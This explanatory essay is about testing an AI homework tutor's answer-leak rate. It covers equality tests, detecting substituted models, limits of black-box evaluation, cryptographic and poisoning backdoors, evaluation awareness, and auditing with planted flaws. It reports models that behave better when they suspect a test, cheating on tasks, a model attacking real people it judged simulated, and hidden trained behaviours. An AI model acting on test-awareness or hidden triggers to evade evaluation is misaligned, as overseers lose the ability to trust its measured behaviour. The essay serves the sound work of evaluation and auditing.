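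Asking the tutor which model it is won't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) asked several open models to identify themselves. The models could usually name their family or developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity also defeated this check in most cases.

### The developer interface and the app

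A dispute over election answers shows why the access route matters. Before the US midterms of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of all answers about how to vote, and one in three of Claude's, were outdated or wrong on a stated fact (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, November 2026). The testers said they got comparable results on the web.

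Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Anthropic says that an election banner directs Claude's users to a voter-information service and that web search, when enabled, finds recent information. A model without search has to rely on what it learned in training, so its answers can be outdated. But if the web results were comparable, voters were getting wrong answers there too. The testers' October announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two routes, so "comparable" could mean error rates that were identical or ten points apart. Settling the question would require sending each question by both routes on the same day and comparing the error rates.

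In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from general benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the website, within seconds of each other. Each prompt went into a fresh chat with personalisation off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and repeated runs agreed slightly more often there.

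Some gaps are much larger than the average. In one benchmark, the model is given an account of a personal dispute, then a second version with right and wrong reversed, and the score is how often it sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often on the website than through the API. A school worried about an AI tutor giving way to students could therefore get very misleading results from an API test.

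Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulating copies of the hidden system prompts. For the five systems with such copies, the average gap, ignoring its direction, fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close it either. They couldn't confirm that the API and the website used the same model, so the cause is unknown. Whatever the cause, the school should test through the app.

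They also released a program that types prompts into the websites automatically, so the school would not have to type them by hand. However, they warn that a company's terms may restrict such programs. They limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours, and at that rate 300 conversations of ten messages each would take 60 hours.

Checking once that a model's API and web versions agree isn't enough. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had chatbots score pseudo-scientific material. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast's scores averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later the API average was 75.0, but 13 of 15 web runs returned a score of 0, so anyone monitoring only the API would have missed the change.

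### Model equality testing

The school could compare the tutor's replies in September and December by reading them, but replies vary from run to run, so some differences mean nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester has a sample of replies from each source and asks whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. The test has four steps:

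1. Send the same prompts to both sources several times, with the same settings, and collect the replies.
2. Measure how similar the replies to each prompt are within each source and between the two sources. The distance is the average similarity within one source, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them.
3. Pool the replies, shuffle the labels that say which source each came from, and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times to see what distances arise by chance.
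4. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Suppose the school sends "just tell me" four times in September and four times in December, and compares only the first word of each reply. All the September replies begin with "What" and all the December ones with "Let's". Two replies have a similarity of 1 if their first words match and 0 if they don't, so the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2. There are 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four:

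| How the "What" replies fall | Number of ways | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All four in one group | 2 | 2 |
| Three in one group, one in the other | 32 | 0.25 |
| Two in each group | 36 | −0.33 |

Only two of the 70 divisions give a distance as large as 2, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. The tutor has probably changed.

Gao and colleagues compared replies of up to 50 tokens by counting the positions at which two replies had the same token. They tried this test on open models that they had altered by compressing them or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test typically detected an alteration about three times in four (its median power was 77.4%). They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Replies from 11 of them differed from those produced by the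 weights Meta had released.

Such a difference isn't proof of cheating, since a company may have compressed the model or set it up differently for legitimate reasons. But some of the services were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

### Partial substitution and honest variation

A company could try to save money without failing this test by answering only some requests with a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a compressed model with replies from the original, the test detected the substitution less often as the compressed model's share fell. A company could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

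*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder to evade. The tester sends each prompt to the service only once, and can use ordinary questions that don't look like a test. The tester also runs each prompt many times on a trusted local copy of the model. All the replies are scored by how predictable their words are to the local copy, and the service's reply is ranked among the local ones. If the service is running the same model, the ranks across all the prompts should spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. Ranks that bunch together suggest a different model. This test detected partial substitution more often than Gao and colleagues' test.

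An honest service may fail a test that checks for one exact distribution of replies, even when it runs the model it claims to. Services choose how random the replies should be, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it, and these settings change the distribution. The tester can widen the range of acceptable results, but then a substituted model may also pass.

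*API-TAIL* (2026), which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October, measures the size of this problem. The company's researchers adjusted both earlier tests to tolerate a range of honest settings. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that answered 10% of them with the main substitute model.

Their own method relies on the idea that legitimate differences in settings shift all the replies a little, while substituting another model makes a few replies stand out. It scores how unlikely each reply is under a local copy of the claimed model. It then adjusts the copy's randomness until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the replies whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above what is expected from the copy. The service fails the check if that count is higher than legitimate settings would explain.

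On 26 honest services offering two open models, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The researchers simulated 10% substitution in 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 combinations, but never detected it in one, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The 26 services did not include ten others that used heavier compression, added their own system prompts or ignored the randomness setting. Commercial tutors nearly always have their own system prompts, so the low false-alarm rate may not apply to them.

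### When no reference copy exists

Both of these newer tests need the model's weights, which companies with closed models keep secret. Without the weights, an outsider can compare the service's outputs only with samples the company vouches for or with the service's earlier outputs.

When someone resells a company's model, the company's official API can serve as the trusted reference. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask the official API obscure factual questions, such as ones with numerical answers, and keep those it answers consistently. Consistent wrong answers are especially useful, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. They then ask the reseller the same questions. In trials with 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that might have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution.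 In the field, 7 of 28 resellers' services gave answers inconsistent with the official ones.

If a small company says its tutor runs on a well-known model, a school could try this on the tutor, provided it will answer questions outside mathematics. A match would be evidence about the model but not about the tutor's instructions or filters. If the tutor belongs to the company that made the model, there is no separate official source to compare it with. The company could supply sample replies, but a match would show only that the tutor behaves like samples the company chose.

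Testers can check without anyone's cooperation whether a model has changed, by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect one extra step of training. They monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned these probabilities.

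Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected model changes from replies alone. With the randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a few leave two tokens almost tied. A tiny change to the model can break such a tie, so these prompts are useful for detecting small changes. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight, one of which matched the provider's public notice that it had redirected a model's name to a different model. An ordinary chat window has no randomness setting, so the school would have to use a less sensitive comparison like Gao and colleagues'.

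Comparing a model's current outputs with earlier samples can only reveal changes since the first sample. If the company was already using a cheaper model that day, the test will show no change for as long as the company keeps using it.

### A changed tutor and a changed leak rate

An equality test checks for any change in the distribution of replies, whereas the certificate covers only one behaviour. Suppose an update makes the tutor open with "Let's look at this together" instead of "What have you tried so far?" Nearly every conversation would change, so the equality test would raise an alarm, but the leak rate could stay the same. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues varied the randomness settings, which alter the distribution of replies by design, accuracy on two benchmarks didn't change significantly.

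The leak rate can also rise without setting off the equality test. In the school's earlier example, 2% of students press hard for the answer, and the tutor leaks it in half of their conversations. If an update made the tutor leak the answer in all of those conversations, the overall leak rate would rise from 2.7% to 3.7%, above the 3% limit. A panel of ordinary opening messages might not detect this, because the change appears only after a student has asked several times.

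Partial substitution could have the same effect. Suppose the usual model handles 90% of conversations and leaks in 1% of those, while a substitute handles the other 10% and leaks in 30% of those. The overall leak rate is then 3.9%. *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution in its worst case, even with the weights of the claimed model.

The school therefore needs to keep running equality tests and grading conversations. Equality tests take little work because nobody has to grade the replies, but only graded conversations can show whether the tutor still meets its limit.

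### A plan for retesting

The plan below assumes a certificate that lasts for a 12-week term. All testing goes through the app, on accounts set up like students'.

| Part | What the school does | What ends the certificate early |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | Sends the same 20 opening messages five times each, every week, and compares the replies with those from the certification date | An alarm that recurs when the school repeats the panel the next day |
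| Fresh cases | Draws and grades 50 new conversations after four weeks and after eight | Five or more leaks in either batch |
| Announcements | Checks the company's release notes and help pages | A new model, or a change to study mode |

The panel stays fixed so that changes in the questions can't cause differences in the replies. The school should keep it private, since a company that knew the test messages could treat them differently. It should also collect more replies on the certification date than in later weeks, perhaps ten to each message, because every weekly test uses that first sample and an unrepresentative one could cause repeated false alarms.

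If each of the 12 weekly tests used the usual threshold of 0.05 and the tests were independent, an unchanged tutor would set off at least one false alarm 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Dividing the 5% risk among the tests, as with certificates for several subjects, lowers each threshold to about 0.004. The repeat on the next day guards against a temporary fault on the company's servers. This stricter rule will miss more of the subtle changes, so the panel mainly checks for large ones, such as a new model.

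A confirmed alarm ends the certificate because the 300 conversations used to certify the tutor came from a version that students no longer use. The new version may be no worse, and may well pass the full test.

Fresh conversations are necessary because the panel can't measure leaks. If the true leak rate is exactly 3%, a batch of 50 will contain five or more leaks only 1.7% of the time. With two batches, the risk of wrongly ending the certificate is at most 3.4%. Each batch would detect a rise to 15% about 89% of the time, but a rise to 6%, twice the limit, only 18% of the time. The smaller rise could easily go unnoticed until the end of the term.

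A certificate needs an expiry date mainly because the service may change after testing. In the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues, services at six of the ten providers changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year on average. If a tutor changes at random, about once a year on average, the chance of a change is 21% within 12 weeks and 63% within a year. Study mode may change more often because its instructions are quick to revise.

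A certificate dated 5 December 2026 would therefore expire on 27 February 2027. To renew it, the school would need 300 new conversations with at most three leaks. It shouldn't count the 100 from the interim checks, because it has already seen those results and some may have come from an earlier version of the tutor. It also can't keep drawing new samples until one passes.

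## Recognising what queries cannot rule out

Even if the company never changes the tutor, 300 test conversations can't establish how it would reply to a message that nobody sent. One tutor might always withhold the answer, while another withholds it unless a student pastes in a whole worksheet, and then fills in every answer. If none of the 300 conversations contains a worksheet, the two tutors will behave identically, and the school can't work out from the transcripts, by any calculation, which one it has. The worksheet is a trigger, a feature of the input that switches a model to different behaviour.

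The school's earlier upper bound still holds, whatever causes the leaks, if the test conversations are a random sample of what students really send. The second tutor could pass such a test only by luck or because students rarely paste in worksheets. The problem arises when worksheets are rare in the tests but common in homework.

### How wrong a random test can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting error can be. The calculation uses four quantities:

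- ε, the probability that a test conversation contains the trigger;
- δ, the probability that a conversation in real use contains it;
- L, the difference in average loss between conversations with the trigger and those without, where loss measures harm from 0 to 1;
- m, the number of test conversations, drawn at random.

The school can give a conversation a loss of 1 if the tutor leaks and 0 if it doesn't, so the average loss is the leak rate. Suppose worksheets appear in one in 10,000 test conversations but in 20% of students' conversations. Then ε = 1/10,000, δ = 0.2 and L = 1. In real use, the first tutor never leaks, while the second leaks in 20% of conversations.

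Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk in use has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the average error over many repetitions of the test, for whichever of the two tutors the method handles worse. The proof has four steps:

1. A test conversation can help to distinguish the tutors only if it contains the trigger, which happens with probability at most ε.
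2. All m conversations therefore miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, the transcripts give no information about which tutor produced them.
3. The tutors' leak rates in use differ by at least δL. If an estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two rates, it is wrong by at least δL/2.
4. Suppose someone picked the tutor by tossing a coin. When the transcripts give no information, the estimate will be on the wrong side half the time. The average error is therefore at least ½ × (1 − ε)ᵐ × δL/2, which is the formula above. The error for the tutor that the method handles worse can't be smaller than this average.

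With 1,000 test conversations, the minimum is about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the school's entire 3% limit. It falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Random test conversations | Chance that at least one contains a worksheet | Minimum worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.8 points |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.2 points |

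A tester needs about 30,000 draws (ln 20 divided by ε) for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once. One sighting might not help much, because the tester would probably report one leak in 30,000 conversations as a tiny leak rate, unless someone noticed the worksheet and knew how often students paste in such worksheets.

The true minimum is about twice as large. The proof counts an error only when the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint. But when both tutors produce the same transcripts, they get the same estimate, and its errors for the two tutors must add up to at least δL. Counting both errors raises the minimum for 1,000 conversations to about 9 points.

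### When the tester chooses the messages

A teacher can paste in a worksheet herself instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. Srivastava has a separate theorem for adaptive testers, who choose each message based on earlier replies. Their minimum error is only (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, that is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the minimum for random tests.

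The bound is so weak because a trigger that an adaptive tester is unlikely to find will rarely affect students either. Such a trigger must have no pattern for the tester to discover. Srivastava builds one from a hash function, which here gives every possible message a random-looking number between 0 and 1. A message is a trigger if its number is below ε. Whatever message the tester sends next has probability ε of being a trigger, so the chance of finding one in m messages is at most mε. A student's message has the same probability ε of being a trigger, so a tester who missed the trigger completely would typically misjudge the leak rate in use by only about ε.

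A large gap requires real conversations to contain something the tester can't produce. Srivastava achieves this with a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever runs the real service knows the secret and can add a matching second part to every message, so δ = 1. A tester without the secret has to guess, and if each part is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

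This theorem depends on a cryptographic assumption, because nobody has proved that such functions exist. It also requires that the tester can't run the function forwards. Otherwise the tester could choose any second part, calculate the first part that matches it and send the pair. If the function has to be secret anyway, a long random password in every real message would work just as well without the cryptographic assumption, as long as no tester ever saw one of those messages. A company that hosts its own tutor wouldn't need either method, because it can see which account sent each message and could treat testers' accounts differently.

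### Probing the model's internal state

Srivastava's last theorem gives the tester white-box access and a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and flags whether a trigger has switched its behaviour. The probe's quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, the same measure as Youden's J for a judge. To estimate the risk in use to within ε_R, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava calculates that a tester needs at most this many conversations from real use, and the same number from tests:

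m = (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

With γ = 0.9, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 49,000 of each. The formula doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in tests, so the probe seems to remove the problem.

The theorem assumes that the model has just two internal states, that the tester knows the probe's error rates, and that the tester has a random sample of real use. A tester with such a sample may not need the probe, because correctly grading about 740 of those conversations would give the leak rate to within 5 percentage points at the same confidence.

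The proof also wrongly counts all 49,000 test conversations towards its estimate of the harm done by triggers. With ε = 1/10,000, only about five of them would contain a trigger. The formula therefore understates the sample needed when triggers are rare in tests, which is the case the theorem is meant to address.

### Undetectable backdoors

An earlier cryptographic result concerns deliberately planted triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden trigger that it alone knows how to use. By changing a few insignificant digits in the amount requested, it can get any application approved, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds nothing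 wrong.

The first version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a checker to the classifier that treats the insignificant digits as a signature on the rest of the application. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the company's chosen decision instead of the normal one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of queries would be enough, however well chosen. Even if the bank obtained some rigged applications, it couldn't make new ones. It also couldn't rely on further training to remove this backdoor.

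The signature version is guaranteed to be hidden only from queries, so someone who read the weights might notice the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that remain hidden from a bank that has the weights and the training data. To plant one, the company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a planted cluster in a large random graph.

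None of this is evidence that any particular model has a backdoor. The result assumes a dishonest trainer, and the white-box version doesn't cover large language models. The rigged inputs also have to be extremely rare in ordinary use, or they would show up in routine tests. Such a backdoor in the school's tutor would not change its leak rate with ordinary students until somebody with the key started handing out rigged messages.

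An attacker also cannot plant a backdoor this secure just by adding bad examples to a model's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on such examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a recogniser the same way. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

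The defender in Kaneko's proof has the model's weights and a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but the school has neither. A backdoor can be easy to reconstruct from such inputs and still be very hard to find without them.

### Ordinary triggers in tutoring

A trigger can also arise without anyone planning it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly on clear roads, and whose owner lives where it always snows. Srivastava also cautions that the theorems describe worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models hide such behaviour. For a tutor, three features of ordinary homework are plausible triggers:

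| Trigger | Why tests may lack it | How it might cause a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A long session | Testers stop after ten replies | The tutor's instructions have less influence after thousands of words of conversation |
| Another language | Testers write in English | A filter that recognises answers in English misses them in Polish |
| A pasted worksheet | Testers type one problem at a time | The tutor treats the sheet as a document to complete |

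The explanations in the last column are guesses, but two of the triggers have related evidence. In the EPFL study, the trained adversary needed about 11 turns on average to get an answer out of Qwen-32B. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and recommended that safety tests match the length of real sessions. For worksheets, Zhang and colleagues found that document services often changed their decisions when the same content arrived in a different file format.

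Unlike a cryptographic trigger, these triggers are easy to test once somebody thinks of them. If the tutor leaks in half of all conversations that begin with a pasted worksheet, the chance that ten such conversations would all be clean is less than 0.1%. The difficulty is knowing what to try. The school's logs are the best guide, and teachers could also ask students to demonstrate how they use the tutor.

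The school can allow for a feature it has noticed but can't test. Suppose its logs show that 2% of conversations are in languages no tester speaks. Even if the tutor leaked in all of those and in 3% of the rest, the overall rate would be 4.9% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03). The school could certify a limit of 4.9% or exclude conversations in those languages from the certificate.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is, or may be, testing it. It is an especially difficult trigger because the test itself can set it off, as with the electro-fink. Suppose a tutor strictly withholds answers when a conversation looks like a test but leaks more when it looks real. If every test looks like a test and every real conversation looks real, the trigger for leaking has ε = 0 and δ = 1. Srivastava's minimum error is then L/4, however many conversations the school runs.

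Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. In one of the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 also reports this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

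The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or whether it then behaved differently. It also doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real use, because a model might have the same suspicion during real work. Such a suspicion can also be wrong, as it was when an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with an AISI security test in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

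cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. A model could be fully aware and still invariant. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

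Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look better behaved than they are. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing those features may have had other effects, but a simpler experiment produced a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

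Tests can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for true and false descriptions. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. For example, if the school's tutor mistook a leak test for a test of mathematical ability, it might show its working and leak more than it does with students.

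Most of these results come from agents in staged safety scenarios, and an ordinary algebra question looks less like a test. But the school's tests could still stand out, for example by coming from new accounts with no history and containing longer, neater messages than real students write. AISI faced a similar problem with coding agents. When it built a more realistic simulation of work inside an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often. That is encouraging, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

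The school can check for this kind of sensitivity with paired inputs. It would run three versions of each conversation: one unchanged, one that mentions a test of AI tutors, and one that mentions a test of whether tutors give away answers. If the leak verdicts differ between versions by more than the noise floor, the tutor is sensitive to being told about a test. Even if they don't, the tutor might still react to subtler signs of a test, such as the empty account.

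### What would restore a guarantee

The theorems prove that, for any test of a certain kind, some pair of models would defeat it. They don't show that commercial tutors are like those models, and ordinary estimates can be informative without a worst-case guarantee. OpenAI has checked some of its own estimates against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then measured the same kinds after the model's release.

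The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method usually predicted the direction correctly. The models also showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

One forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and overall the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, rather than to changes in what users wrote. They also regenerated only one reply per conversation. They left out conversations with file attachments, so their method would miss a conversation in which a student uploads a worksheet.

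Outsiders can do something similar with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the public WildChat dataset. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and by far more for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained few long sessions. For the school, an error of a factor of three could turn a true leak rate of 3% into an estimate of 1% or 9%. That is too imprecise for a certificate with a 3% limit, but it would usually be enough to tell a tutor that leaks 1% of the time from one that leaks 30%.

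A guarantee needs the stronger assumption that the test inputs are drawn at random from actual use and that the product cannot tell the tests from real use. Inputs include everything the product receives, such as the account type, stored memories, attachments and the time of day. Under this assumption, a trigger is as likely to appear in a test as in use, so ε = δ. A trigger present in a fifth of students' conversations would appear in about 60 of the school's 300. The upper confidence bound then covers leaks from every trigger, including those nobody has thought of. With ε = δ and 300 conversations, Srivastava's minimum error is at most about 0.03 points for any value of δ.

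Small departures from the assumption raise the bound by a limited amount. Suppose the school would have to replace 5% of its test population to match real use. The leak rate in use could then be at most 5 points higher than in the tests, so an upper bound of 3% would become 8%. Srivastava makes the same allowance for testers who have only an approximation of real use. It is hard to know that the mismatch is 5%, particularly if it includes signs of testing that only the model detects.

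The school can come closest to meeting the assumption by grading a random sample of its students' past conversations, with their permission. The tutor can't recognise these as tests, because no tester took part. But students who refuse permission may use the tutor differently from those who agree, and students who know a teacher may read their chats may ask for the answer less often.

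## Deciding what further access to ask for

Grading a random sample of past conversations resembles the work of Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audits algorithms. She studies records of how a system treated real people. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe, she rejects the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. If she is right, the school has little reason to ask the company for more access.

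### The case against black-box audits, and a reply

Casper and colleagues list five limitations of black-box access, and O'Neil answers each of them:

| Limitation | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones matter and miss unusual failures | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get instead of guessing |
| Auditors can't study components, such as filters, separately | True, but an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is someone else's job |
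| Results can mislead, for example when a system passes tests for discrimination but its reasoning is biased | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results offer little help in fixing failures | True, but an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest |

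O'Neil accepts the facts about components, explanations and repairs. On these points, she disagrees with Casper and colleagues about the purpose of an audit. She thinks an audit should find out whether a system harms people, while they also want it to explain the system's decisions and help developers debug it. The auditor can't always choose between these aims because, as Casper and colleagues point out, people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation in some places, including the European Union.

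The disagreement about historical data is partly factual. Records show how a tutor treated students who have already used it, but not how it would respond to an excuse nobody has tried. The two sides also seem to mean different things by "black-box". O'Neil often gets her data from the company that runs the algorithm, sometimes because a regulator insists on it. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, such records are closer to outside-the-box access. An auditor who has them knows far more than a school with only a chat window.

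They also disagree about whether a system's reasoning matters if its behaviour is acceptable. O'Neil doesn't address the risk that a developer who knows the tests will tailor the system's outputs to them. New, private test cases would make this harder.

Some claims about how a system works cannot be tested with queries. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks with different internal wiring. If a tester sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. O'Neil could accept this result without changing her mind, because her kind of audit would give two systems the same verdict if their treatment of people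 never differed.

O'Neil's approach is the right one for the school's leak rate. The school needs more access if it wants to know why the tutor leaks, or what the tutor would do in circumstances the records don't cover. Even then, the school needn't ask for a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run their own programs on a model through the company's systems but cannot copy it.

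### Audits with planted flaws

Researchers can measure what an auditor misses by planting flaws in a system and seeing whether the auditor finds them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial, then made three flawed copies of each, with one kind of flaw per copy:

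- The model predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, so that a 20% risk became about 8%.
- The model reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age.
- The predicted risk suddenly jumped or dropped above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could invent any patients but saw only the model's predictions for them. It was told to look for these three kinds of problem, but not that some had been planted.

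GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs count as only 24 independent results, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversals.

It also reported many false or trivial problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% failed their test. Most of those that failed were real features of the models but too small to pass. About 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first, which would help a user who knew there was one. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs Liu and Yang couldn't find the first problem on the list.

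The study provides little evidence about the value of seeing a model's weights. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write a formula that reproduced their predictions. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% when GPT-6 Astra could only send queries. Both networks were clean, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws. The networks are also much easier to explore than a tutor, because each takes 25 numbers about a patient and returns one.

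In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic gave teams different levels of access to a language model with a hidden objective, but one model is a narrow basis for comparing kinds of access. A successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to avoid admitting it. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

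| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, with control of the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three black-box tools in which a second model writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than the honesty tool, but how much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier to audit of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the same training in concealment.

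The school still needs further access. The three best tools count as black-box, but they work by having the model continue raw text, finish a reply that the auditor has started, or write the user's next message. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow any of these or let the school set the system prompt. The school therefore has less access than the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time.

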